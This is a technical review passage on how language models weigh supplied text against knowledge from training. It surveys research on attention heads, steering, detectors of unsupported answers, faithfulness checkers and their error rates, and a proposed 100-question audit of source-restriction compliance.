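### Memory heads and context heads

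Jin and colleagues distinguish between memory heads, which are attention heads that mainly retrieve answers learned in training, and context heads, which mainly retrieve answers from the document. To find them among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, they replaced the false capital in the document with a meaningless token and measured how much the resulting change in each head, taken alone, shifted the balance between the two answers. Their method, PH3, then sets the output of the unwanted heads to zero.

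Across eight models, removing attention heads that promoted the document's answer raised the share of memorized answers on questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that promoted the memorized answer raised the share of document answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using the capitals questions also shifted answers about languages, countries and continents, but less consistently.

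They compared PH3 with a written instruction to answer from the document. The table gives the percentage of document answers from Llama 2 7B.

| False text | No change | Instruction | Heads removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 53.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Same claim rewritten as a document | 4.0 | 2.2 | 73.4 | 85.3 |

When Llama 2 was given a single sentence, telling it to use the text worked about as well as removing attention heads. When it was given a fuller document, the instruction had no useful effect, but removing heads produced the document's answer 73% of the time. Llama 2 must therefore have been able to find the answer in the document, so misreading can't explain most of its failures. Unlike Llama 2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J gave the document's answer about three quarters of the time when told to use such documents. All three models are old, and current assistants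 have had far more training in following instructions.

Removing heads could also damage other abilities, because a head may do more than one job. Jin and colleagues did not measure this damage.

### When one head serves both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the text. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer when a single false sentence created the conflict. The increases ranged from 0.11 to 0.18. When a coherent false paragraph replaced the sentence, removing two of these heads reduced that probability, by 0.13 and 0.17. Jeripity Venkata accordingly describes memory heads and context heads as divided by their dominant function rather than an exclusive one.

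Removing many heads at once can also work less well than removing a few. In one test with false paragraphs, the probability of the answer the researchers wanted rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when they removed the best head and to 0.24 when they removed the best three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the best ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which can change what they do.

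Their remedy, JuICE ("just run twice"), avoids this by running the model two times. It uses four examples to select a few heads, typically five, that have the desired effect across different kinds of conflict. In the first run it leaves the model unchanged and records those heads' outputs, so changes to early heads can't distort the recorded outputs. In the second it adds a multiple of each recorded output to the same head's output, positive to strengthen the head or negative to weaken it.

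The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text, averaged over five test sets.

| Model | No change | Instruction | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 45.0 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

These are base models, so the small effect of the instruction is unsurprising. The averages also overstate how well JuICE enforces a source restriction. Much of Llama 3's gain came from completing proverbs with unusual endings, where its score rose from 24% to 75%. On passages with swapped answers, a task much closer to following a source restriction, the model scored 35.3% with JuICE and 33.4% with the instruction alone.

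The reverse experiment is better evidence on whether supplied text makes a model's memory unavailable. Given a coherent false paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the true answer to only 0.2% of factual questions. When the researchers used JuICE to strengthen the model's use of memory, it gave the true answer to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it reached with no conflicting text. The paragraph had outweighed the trained answers without making them unavailable. This doesn't show that those answers were affecting the model's output before the researchers intervened, and the prompts didn't tell the model to use only the supplied text.

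Li, Chen and Tong also built a mathematical model of a two-layer network in which one head both recalls facts and copies from the prompt. In slightly changed notation, it gives the trained answer when

wₘ × exp(aₘ) > wₜ × exp(aₜ)

where aₘ and aₜ are how strongly the head attends to the cue for memory and the cue in the text, and wₘ and wₜ are how strongly it then promotes each answer. They prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. Neither side of the inequality is ever zero, so in this model one source can only outweigh the other.

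The balance is also sensitive to wording. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on false statements, without telling them which source to use. Changing only the prompt's form, from a plain question to a sentence starting "Of course", shifted how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer it had learned in training by 95 percentage points. The training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in Mistral's Ministral-3 Instruct models. Because wording has such a large effect, the attention heads an experiment identifies with one template may matter much less under another.

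### A single direction that selects the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to instructions to use or ignore the context. One of their passages describes Bamako as the capital of Lima, in the heart of Peru. The model has to complete "Bamako, the capital of" with "Lima" when the prompt says to consider only the context, and with "Mali" when it says to ignore the context. A question counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right.

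The assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B got about 90% of these pairs right after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, and about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

To find where the instruction takes effect, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. They then copied the attention heads' contributions to the final token from one run into the other. Copying the contributions from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the document's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to select which source to use, and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it.

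They then searched the running state after layer 16 for one direction that carries this choice. If h is the state and u is a direction of length 1, they replaced h with

h − (u · h)u + cu

which removes whatever the state already had along that direction and puts in a chosen value c. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for the document or −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right this way, against 95% with written instructions in the same comparison.

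The direction also worked on versions of Llama without this fine-tuning. When steered along it, the ordinary assistant got 73% of pairs right, well above its score with written instructions. The base model got none right by itself, but with ten worked examples it did better than the fine-tuned model under the same steering. Minder and colleagues found separate directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, and each also worked on other versions of the same model. Across versions of Llama, the more the two instructions separated the model's internal states along the direction, the better the model followed them (correlation 0.91).

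These results favor the view that models can obey. An instruction can determine which source the model uses before the answer reaches the final token, so the model may not have to suppress a trained answer that is already there. The 73% figure also suggests that some models can choose between sources but fail because the written instruction doesn't change their internal state enough.

In these prompts, the passage comes before the instruction to use only the supplied text. In a model of this kind, each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the model has already processed the passage with all its knowledge available when it reaches the instruction. Whatever knowledge "Bamako" activated is still in the earlier states. These results therefore don't show that the instruction switches parametric knowledge off. Placing the instruction before the passage could affect how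 the model reads it, but these prompts don't test that.

The task also gives the model a choice between two ready answers. Steering worked better when the model could copy the answer than when the passage changed only one step of a calculation, and a request to list the main risks in a company's report is even less like this test. The largest of the three models has 9 billion parameters. Much larger models produced the perfect scores on one-sentence documents, and nobody has published a comparable search inside GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

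### Detecting unsupported answers from internal states

If a model's memory and the supplied text leave different traces inside it, software could use those traces to flag unsupported answers. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built such a detector from two scores in *ReDeEP*.

The external context score estimates how much a head helps the model use the document. For each token of the answer, the software takes the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives most weight, averages their final states, and measures how similar that average is to the state of the answer token. The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. The software converts the running state into word probabilities just before and just after the layer, and measures how far the two sets differ. ReDeEP combines the scores as

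H = Σ αP − Σ βE

where P is the parametric score of selected late feed-forward layers, E is the context score of selected heads, and α and β are positive weights. It averages H over the answer, and a high value suggests unsupported content.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones, and the late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on unsupported answers. Sun and colleagues also found that supported answers were less likely when they added noise to the selected heads, or amplified the selected feed-forward layers, than when they did the same to other heads or layers.

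The ReDeEP paper measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random unsupported answer a higher score than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across three Llama models, the version of ReDeEP that scores whole chunks of text reached 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people have checked for unsupported content, and 0.74 to 0.84 on the smaller Dolly set. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, it scored only slightly higher than RAGAS, which checks only the finished answer (0.75 against 0.73).

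Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a serious problem with the RAGTruth result. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and models make far more unsupported claims when they turn structured data into prose than in the other two tasks. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B and the version of ReDeEP that scores single tokens.

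| Task | Answers with unsupported content (%) | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 86 | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52 | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46 | 0.58 |
| All three together | | 0.73 |

A rule that flags every answer written from structured data, without examining the answer, gets 0.71 on the full set. Much of ReDeEP's apparent success may therefore come from picking up differences between tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly with Llama 3 8B, its AUC was 0.50. Simpler detectors that use internal states also fell to near chance on new data.

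Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) tried to measure the use of each source more directly in *LUMINA*. They replace the document with random ones and check how much the probabilities of the next word change. If they barely change, the model was making little use of the document. To measure the use of memory, they check how late in the network the model settles on its next word, on the theory that late changes come from stored knowledge. LUMINA exceeded an AUC of 0.9 on HalluRAG, another set of labelled answers, with four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

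Yeh and colleagues also tested the scores by removing the documents, and the memory score rose as predicted. But late settling isn't specific to memory, since Minder and colleagues found that the document's answer also appears late. The document swap is more convincing because it tests whether the text affects the answer.

Other detectors aim to be faster or easier to interpret. *LatentAudit* (2026) uses a single distance measure on a model's internal states, and came within 0.6 AUC points (on a 100-point scale) of GPT-4o when judging Llama-3-8B's answers. It takes under a millisecond per answer, compared with more than five seconds for GPT-4o. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates the running state into features that are easier to interpret, although Dubanowska and colleagues found no consistent benefit from such features in their tests.

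Outsiders can't read the internal states of closed models. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, trained a detector on ReDeEP-style scores from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to check answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The detector may help find unsupported claims, but Qwen's internal states can't show whether GPT-4.1-mini drew on the supplied text or its parametric knowledge.

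None of these benchmarks tests for the hidden influence of memory on supported answers. Their labels record only whether an answer contains unsupported content, so a detector that correctly flagged this influence would lose points. A better test would use two copies of a small model, one trained without certain facts, as Zhang and Stadie did with forecasts. Both copies would answer from documents that state those facts, and a useful detector would have to tell their answers apart even when the wording was identical.

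## How fallback is detected and measured

Most people who use a commercial model have only its answer and the text they supplied, but they can still run two kinds of test. In a support check, they compare the answer with the text to find claims the text doesn't support. In a test of origin, they change or remove part of the text and run the model again to see whether the answer depended on that part. The leaderboard rates come from support checks.

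### Checking claims against the text

A full support check splits the response into claims, finds the passage relevant to each one, and judges whether that passage supports it. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines, in which a guest accepted bad weather as an excuse but not labor problems. According to a summary of the interview, some airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That sentence makes four claims, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each cover both weather and labor. Nothing in the interview supports the claim that experts disagree about the weather, and a quick reader could easily miss the error.

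A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Running that many comparisons with a large model is expensive, so some developers train small models only for this task.

To train MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a document supports a claim, Tang, Laban and Durrett needed examples of subtle errors. They had GPT-4 write two sentences that together, but not separately, support a given fact, and then write a document containing both. GPT-4 then wrote a second document without one of the sentences, so that it no longer supported the fact. The training set combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an older dataset.

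The MiniCheck paper measures its claim checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. Across ten sets of human-labelled claims, MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, is also a small trained model. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents this as an advantage over a model judge, a general language model given the text, the response and grading instructions. Vectara worries that using one language model to grade another creates an "echo chamber". However, a user can describe the restriction to a model judge in words, including which background knowledge to allow.

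MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if any one of the supplied documents supports it. That rule suits a search that returns many irrelevant passages, but it misses disagreement between documents. If a model used its memory to choose between the Ukraine and Brazil passages, MiniCheck would still count its answer as supported.

### What people found in FaithBench

Researchers test checkers against human labels, and many sets of labels record only whether a claim has support. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, also asked annotators what kind of error they had found. They took articles from Vectara's older leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. Annotators marked the faulty words in each summary and gave them one of three labels:

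- Unwanted: the summary contradicts the article or adds something without support.
- Benign: the article doesn't contain the information, but general knowledge supports it.
- Questionable: the classification is unclear.

The benign label is the closest measure of fallback in this work, because a true fact that isn't in the article most likely came from the model's training. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives each of 750 summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose. By this count, 203 summaries had no errors. Of the other 547, 396 were labeled unwanted, 67 questionable and 84 benign, so benign errors were the worst problem in 15% of the faulty summaries.

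The share of unsupported claims that come from memory may not be 15%, because that figure counts summaries rather than individual claims. A summary with three benign additions and one contradiction counts only as unwanted. A summary that adds an outdated or mistaken fact from memory also counts as unwanted. Annotators often disagreed about which errors were benign. In Vectara's separate sample of DeepSeek-R1's summaries, the corresponding share was 72%. Both samples consist of articles on which checkers had disagreed, so neither share describes ordinary use.

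That selection also makes FaithBench very hard for checkers. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy on FaithBench summaries and on RAGTruth summaries, which were not chosen for difficulty. Each checker judged whole summaries, and the two judges in the middle rows used the grading prompt from Google's FACTS benchmark.

| Checker | RAGTruth (%) | FaithBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 64.4 | 52.6 |
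| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini as judge | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| FaithJudge (o3-mini with labelled examples) | | 84.0 |

HHEM's score on FaithBench is a little unfair to it, because Bao and colleagues used HHEM, among other checkers, to find the difficult articles. But HHEM also did worse than the other three on RAGTruth, even though its developers trained it partly on RAGTruth's training examples.

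Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but it lowered the larger MiniCheck's average over four datasets from 73.5% to 71.2%. Tang, Laban and Durrett also found that splitting brought no consistent gain and cost two to four times as much. The better reason to split a response is to let a person see which claim failed.

FaithJudge, in the last row, is Vectara's attempt to improve on these results. Before judging each FaithBench summary, o3-mini reads nine other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. The gain of 15 points over o3-mini without examples is large, but to get it on a new contract, a user would first have to label several answers about that contract.

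The 84% also leaves out benign and questionable errors. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%), but it flagged only 34 of the 84 benign ones. When given "benign" as a separate verdict, it chose that for 10 of the 84 and labeled 51 consistent with the article. So the best checker in the comparison missed most of the true additions, which a source restriction is meant to prevent.

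Faithfulness checks often catch errors that have nothing to do with a model's memory. A poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows FaithJudge's evaluation of Grok-3's summary of a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The article called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok-3 dropped the "reportedly". The article also said that the plant was once slated for the city of Xiamen, but Grok-3 wrote that it had moved from there. FaithJudge flagged both changes, though a model could make either one without knowing anything about chemicals or Xiamen.

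### Mistakes in the human labels

Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels among 1,749 claims from 14 datasets. Four models judged every claim, and the researchers then reviewed the 344 claims where a model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges approved its reasoning. They found 117 with the wrong label and 159 that people could reasonably judge either way. Together these make up about 16% of the collection, and the true share could be higher because the researchers didn't review the rest.

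Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims dropped the larger successor to the original MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine checkers. A difference of a few points therefore isn't a good reason to choose one checker over another.

About a fifth of the ambiguous cases depended on knowledge that the document didn't contain. One depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" name the same football club, which a fan knows but another annotator may not. A checker can't be more exact about such cases than the rule it applies, so anyone who measures obedience has to decide beforehand which background knowledge counts as part of reading the text.

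Seo and colleagues also found that putting nine worked examples in the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models they tried as judges. Unlike FaithJudge's examples, these didn't have to concern the same document as the answer being judged. A user can write nine examples in an afternoon, including one answer that should fail because it adds a true statement that isn't in the supplied text.

### How false alarms inflate a rate

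Suppose 5% of a model's responses are bad, and a checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 responses, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The checker flags 40 bad responses and 95 good ones, so the measured rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

In general, if p is the true share of bad responses, s the share of bad ones that the checker catches, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

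q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

A user who knows s and f can work backwards:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in f. When f is really 10%, assuming 8% raises the estimate to 7.6%, and assuming 12% lowers it to 2.2%. False alarms have this much effect because good responses far outnumber bad ones.

At FaithJudge's error rates on FaithBench, a model that made no mistakes would still appear to fail on 13% of its summaries. False alarms are probably rarer on easier articles, so s and f are safe to use only if the user measures them by rereading a sample of flagged and unflagged responses to their own documents.

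Splitting responses into claims can make the problem worse. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good claims, a flawless response with 30 claims has a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

Judges also differ in strictness. In a test by FaithJudge's developers, three models judged the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them, o3-mini itself flagged 64, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. A published rate for o3-mini could be 6% or 18% depending only on the judge. The three judges agreed much more on how the models ranked. All of them ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three, and none ranked itself above a model that the other two ranked above it. A rate from a model judge is therefore more useful for comparing two models or two prompts than for measuring how often either one fails.

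### Judges that know the answer

When a model judge is told to compare a response only with the text, it too must set aside its parametric knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze tested whether GPT-4o obeys this restriction. Two people and GPT-4o each graded 50 free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect against reference answers, some of which came from false passages.

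They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Imagine two graders who each pass 80% of answers. By chance they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

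GPT-4o's kappa with the human graders averaged 0.79, while the human graders' kappa with each other was 0.90. The paper treats this difference as significant, but it is very small in a sample of 50 answers. For the imaginary graders above, about two more agreements would raise kappa from 0.79 to 0.90. GPT-4o's figure may also be too high, because the researchers tried several grading prompts and kept the one that agreed best with the human graders.

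In one disagreement, the question asks whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the false passage recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer is "Yes". The model under test repeated the passage's advice, as instructed, and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun, Bai and Dredze report that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge in such cases, but they print only this example and don't count the others. GPT-5 did much better when Lee and colleagues tested grading directly, so newer judges may have less of this problem when the reference is short.

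A judge's own knowledge can make a model look less or more obedient than it is. The judge may fail an answer that faithfully follows a false document, or pass a correct addition to a true but incomplete one, as may have happened with *Weekly Idol*. In both cases, it helps to have the judge quote the sentence that supports each claim and to have software confirm that the quotation appears in the document.

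### Finding out where an answer came from

Even an accurate support check cannot show whether the model took a supported claim from the document. That requires changing what the model receives. Suppose a museum guide states that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and a model that may use only the guide answers "1889". The user can run four further tests to find out whether the answer came from the guide.

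The easiest test is to ask the question without the guide. If the model still answers "1889", it could have answered from memory when it had the guide, but it may not have. If it doesn't know, the guide probably supplied the date, although a document can also help a model recall something it couldn't produce unprompted. This closed-book answer is most useful for interpreting the other tests.

Models sometimes agree with whatever a question suggests, so the wording of a closed-book question matters. Sun, Bai and Dredze used a strict consistency check that removed nearly 80% of about 13,700 questions for Mistral-7B and almost 99% for OLMo2-7B. A user who asks an open question three times and looks for the same answer each time will lose fewer questions, but will count some lucky guesses as knowledge.

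The next test is to change 1889 to 1893 in the guide and ask again. If the model answers "1893", the document controlled its answer, and if it still answers "1889", that is override. Any other clues to the old date have to change too, because a model could work out 1889 from a mention of the centenary in 1989.

Changing a fact in the guide tests how a model uses the altered version, but not necessarily how it used the original. A model might follow the guide when it conflicts with the model's memory and rely on memory when the two agree. Wallat and colleagues, who propose this kind of test for citations but didn't run it, suggest that the reverse is also possible, because a model that used the original document may turn to memory once someone alters it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original citation was false, though it still violates an instruction to use only the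 supplied text.

To test whether a model fills gaps with knowledge from its training, the user deletes the fact that answers the question, such as an opening date, and anything that implies it, but leaves the rest of the page. A model that follows the instruction to use only the supplied text will decline to answer. Deleting the whole page is a weaker test, because a model can easily recognize that an empty or unrelated document doesn't answer the question.

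Finally, the user can plant an invented fact, such as a sentence naming a fictitious locksmith who made the tower's first set of keys, and ask who made them. No model can know the name from training, so a correct reply shows that the model can find a fact in a document of that length. It doesn't show whether the model would ignore a remembered answer, because the model has none for this question. But the share of planted facts that a model misses estimates how often it misreads. Without that estimate, a user can't tell whether a wrong answer on an altered page comes from disobedience or misreading.

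### Measuring the effect of each sentence

Removing sentences by hand is laborious when a document has hundreds of them and nobody knows which ones matter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. The paper distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. A model may misread a sentence and make a statement that the sentence doesn't support, or it may produce a statement from memory that a sentence in the document also supports.

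ContextCite looks for causes. It takes a statement that the model has already written, deletes a random selection of the document's sentences, and measures how probable the same statement is now. After repeating this with different selections, it fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the statement, d is the number of sentences, and each v is 1 if its sentence stayed and 0 if ContextCite deleted it. The weight w of a sentence is its score. The logarithm of the odds replaces the probability itself because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

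Suppose the statement "the tower opened in 1889" has a probability of 90% when the sentence with the date is present and 20% when it is missing. The log-odds are 2.2 and −1.4, so the sentence's weight is the difference, 3.6. If the model learned the date well in training, the probabilities might be 97% and 95%, and the weight is only about 0.5. If no sentence has much weight for a statement, the model could have written that statement without the document.

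The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a few sentences explain each statement. This keeps the number of runs small. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the document's 98 sentences were responsible for the statement. 32 runs were enough to identify them, whereas deleting sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using question-answering and news-summary tasks. They deleted the sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less probable the statement became. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as the simpler methods they tested. One of those methods, which used the models' attention weights, worked almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. This is a reason not to treat attention weights as evidence of where an answer came from.

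They also combined the two kinds of test by using ContextCite to find the sentences behind an answer, then giving Llama only those sentences and asking whether the answer was correct. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than giving Llama the whole document. The same approach could detect a model that answers from memory and cites a sentence that merely mentions the subject.

ContextCite has limits as a detector of fallback. It needs the probability that the model assigns to a fixed statement, which companies don't always provide. It also holds the earlier part of the response constant, so if the model has already written "1889" in its first line, a second mention may seem independent of the document because the model can copy the first. And a low weight shows only that memory would have been enough, so the model may still have used the document.

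### Citations that the model adds afterwards

Users often take a citation as evidence that the answer came from the cited source, but many systems add citations after writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe designs in which software searches for documents that agree with what the model has already written. Such a citation can be correct and help a reader check the claim, but it can't show how the model arrived at it.

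The experiment used Command R+ because the model writes its own citations, which should give it a better chance of citing what it used. However, it adds them only after drafting a full answer. It predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lacked a real connection to the document. This figure comes from the test with pasted phrases, not from ordinary citations, and is how often Command R+ cited an altered document that was relevant to the question. The rate was 55% for altered documents that the model had already cited for something else, and 12% for random documents. The 12% rate is better evidence of word-matching alone, because a relevant document may also contain real support nearby.

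A stricter test of a citation is to change the cited sentence and ask the question again, or to run ContextCite and see whether the cited sentence has any weight. A user who only wants to verify a claim needs neither test, because reading the cited sentence is enough. Whether the answer came from the supplied text or from the model's training matters once the same system will answer thousands of questions that nobody checks.

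### An audit on 100 questions

A user can combine these tests into an audit of their own model, documents and instruction. The audit requires 100 questions, preferably taken from real requests, each with its answer in one place in the documents. For each question, the user prepares three altered copies of the document: one with the answer changed, one with it removed, and one with an invented fact added near the answer.

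The model then answers each question four times: without a document, with the original, with the changed copy, and with the copy that lacks the answer. It also answers a separate question about the invented fact, for a total of 500 replies. Each reply needs a new conversation, because models follow a document less often once they have answered the question. Web search has to be off, and the instruction should give the model a way to abstain, such as writing NOT STATED.

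The margin of error for a rate p from n questions is roughly

m = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which should cover the true rate about 95% of the time. The table applies it to invented results for a model that knew 60 of the 100 answers without a document.

| Rate | Formula | Example | Fallback it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Original answers given from changed copies ÷ questions the model knew | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% ± 8 | Use of memory when the document agrees |
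| Gap-filling | Answers given when the fact is missing ÷ all questions | 18 ÷ 100 = 18% ± 8 | Outside facts added to supported answers |
| Additions | Replies to originals with an unsupported claim ÷ all questions | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% ± 6 | Remembered facts that the document also contains |
| Needless refusal | Abstentions on originals ÷ all questions | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% ± 4 | All of it (a check on excess caution) |
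| Misreading | Invented facts missed ÷ all questions | 3 ÷ 100 = 3% ± 3 | All of it (a check on reading) |

The denominator of the override rate is 60 because a model can't fall back on an answer it doesn't have. The other 40 questions are still worth checking. If the model gives the original answer to one of them after reading the changed copy, the user probably left a trace of that answer in the text, or the document helped the model remember it.

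The gap-filling rate counts any answer, true or false. If 14 of the 18 match the deleted fact, those 14 most likely came from memory, and the other four are guesses or mistaken memories. A model with a 3% misreading rate on invented facts probably misreads a similar share of the changed ones, so misreading could explain only about 3 of the 10 points in the override figure.

A person should judge the additions, because an automated checker would miss many of the true ones. Judging 100 short replies takes an hour or two. Anyone who uses a checker instead has to correct the rate for false alarms, and the real margin of error is then wider than the formula gives.

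The formula is also unreliable when a model has very few lapses. If it has none, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true lapse rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of questions, or 3% for 100 questions and 5% for 60. Halving any margin takes four times as many questions. The formula understates the margin when all 100 questions are about one manual, because a single confusing page can cause several failures.

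Comparing two instructions on the same questions is more efficient, because only the questions on which they differ matter. If a new instruction fixes b failures and causes c new ones, the improvement is (b − c) / n, with a margin of

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose a change to the prompt, tested on the same 100 questions, fixes 10 cases where the model filled gaps in the text from memory and causes 2 new ones. The improvement is 8 percentage points, give or take 7, so it is probably real. Comparing only the overall rates, 18% before and 10% after, each with its own margin of error, would have left that in doubt.

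None of these rates covers hidden influence on judgments, such as which risks a model picks out of a company's report. Most users can't run the test against real forecasts, but they can run a cruder one by replacing the company's name and other identifying details throughout the report and asking for the main risks again. Because models vary from run to run, users also need to repeat the original request on the unaltered report. If the lists differ in substance for 30 of 100 reports after renaming and for 18 of 100 without it, the name accounts for roughly 12 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is also about 12 points, so 100 reports are barely enough to detect an effect of this size. The test also misses any influence that remains because the model recognises the company despite the changes.

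## What reduces fallback and at what cost

The easiest way to reduce fallback is to reword the request. People who run a model themselves can also change how it chooses each word or train it further, and a company can add software that checks the answers or disguises the documents. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on documents containing false statements, so they know more about reducing override than gap-filling or hidden influence.

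### Wording the instruction

The usual advice is to state the limit explicitly, have the model quote the relevant sentences before it answers, and let it abstain. An early experiment suggests that permission to abstain does little without the explicit limit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about recent events, with search results that often lacked the answer. Every question offered "I don't know" as a choice, but the model picked it for only 31% of the questions it should have declined. Adding "based on the given text" to the question raised that to 65%.

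They also tried presenting the passage as someone's opinion. The prompt put the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and ended the question with "in Bob's opinion?" They reasoned that people can answer a factual question from memory but have to read Bob's words to know what he thinks. The table gives GPT-3.5's results. The memorization ratio, Longpre and colleagues' measure of how often a model keeps its trained answer, comes from a separate test with false passages.

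| Prompt | Memorization ratio (%) | Correct abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6 | 65.3 |
| Separate instruction to use the text | 17.7 | 81.6 |
| Opinion framing | 11.0 | 83.3 |
| Opinion framing and instruction | 9.1 | 87.8 |

Worked examples in the prompt could help or hurt. With up to 16 examples based on false passages, the ratio for the last prompt in the table fell to 3.0%. With examples based on ordinary true passages, the ratio for the plain question rose from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer such examples without reading the text. A user who adds examples should therefore include some whose passages contradict common knowledge.

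GPT-3.5 answered all the answerable questions correctly under every prompt, so its extra caution did not reduce its accuracy on them. With three worked examples in the prompt, combining the opinion framing with an instruction raised Llama 2 7B's correct abstentions from 69% to 92% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 57% to 44%.

Opinion framing is now mostly of historical interest, and later tests show that no wording works everywhere. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tried the same prompts on newer models. On ConFiQA, the paper's own test of false passages, Llama-3-8B followed the passage in 36% of its answers, but in 26% when the prompt added "based on the given text". On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, the same words raised the share from 61% to 86%. Part of that contrast comes from scoring, because ConFiQA rejects replies that also mention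 the true answer. For Qwen2-7B, the phrase helped on both tests.

None of these experiments compares "use only this document" with "do not use your own knowledge", so none supports the common claim that the first works better. Every phrase that Zhou and colleagues added was an instruction about what to use. Sun, Bai and Dredze varied how forceful the instruction was, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt, which produced the perfect scores on one-sentence documents, contained both forms. Without a comparison on the same questions, the sensible choice is to include both. Repeating the passage can also help, though it gives that passage more weight than the others.

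### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

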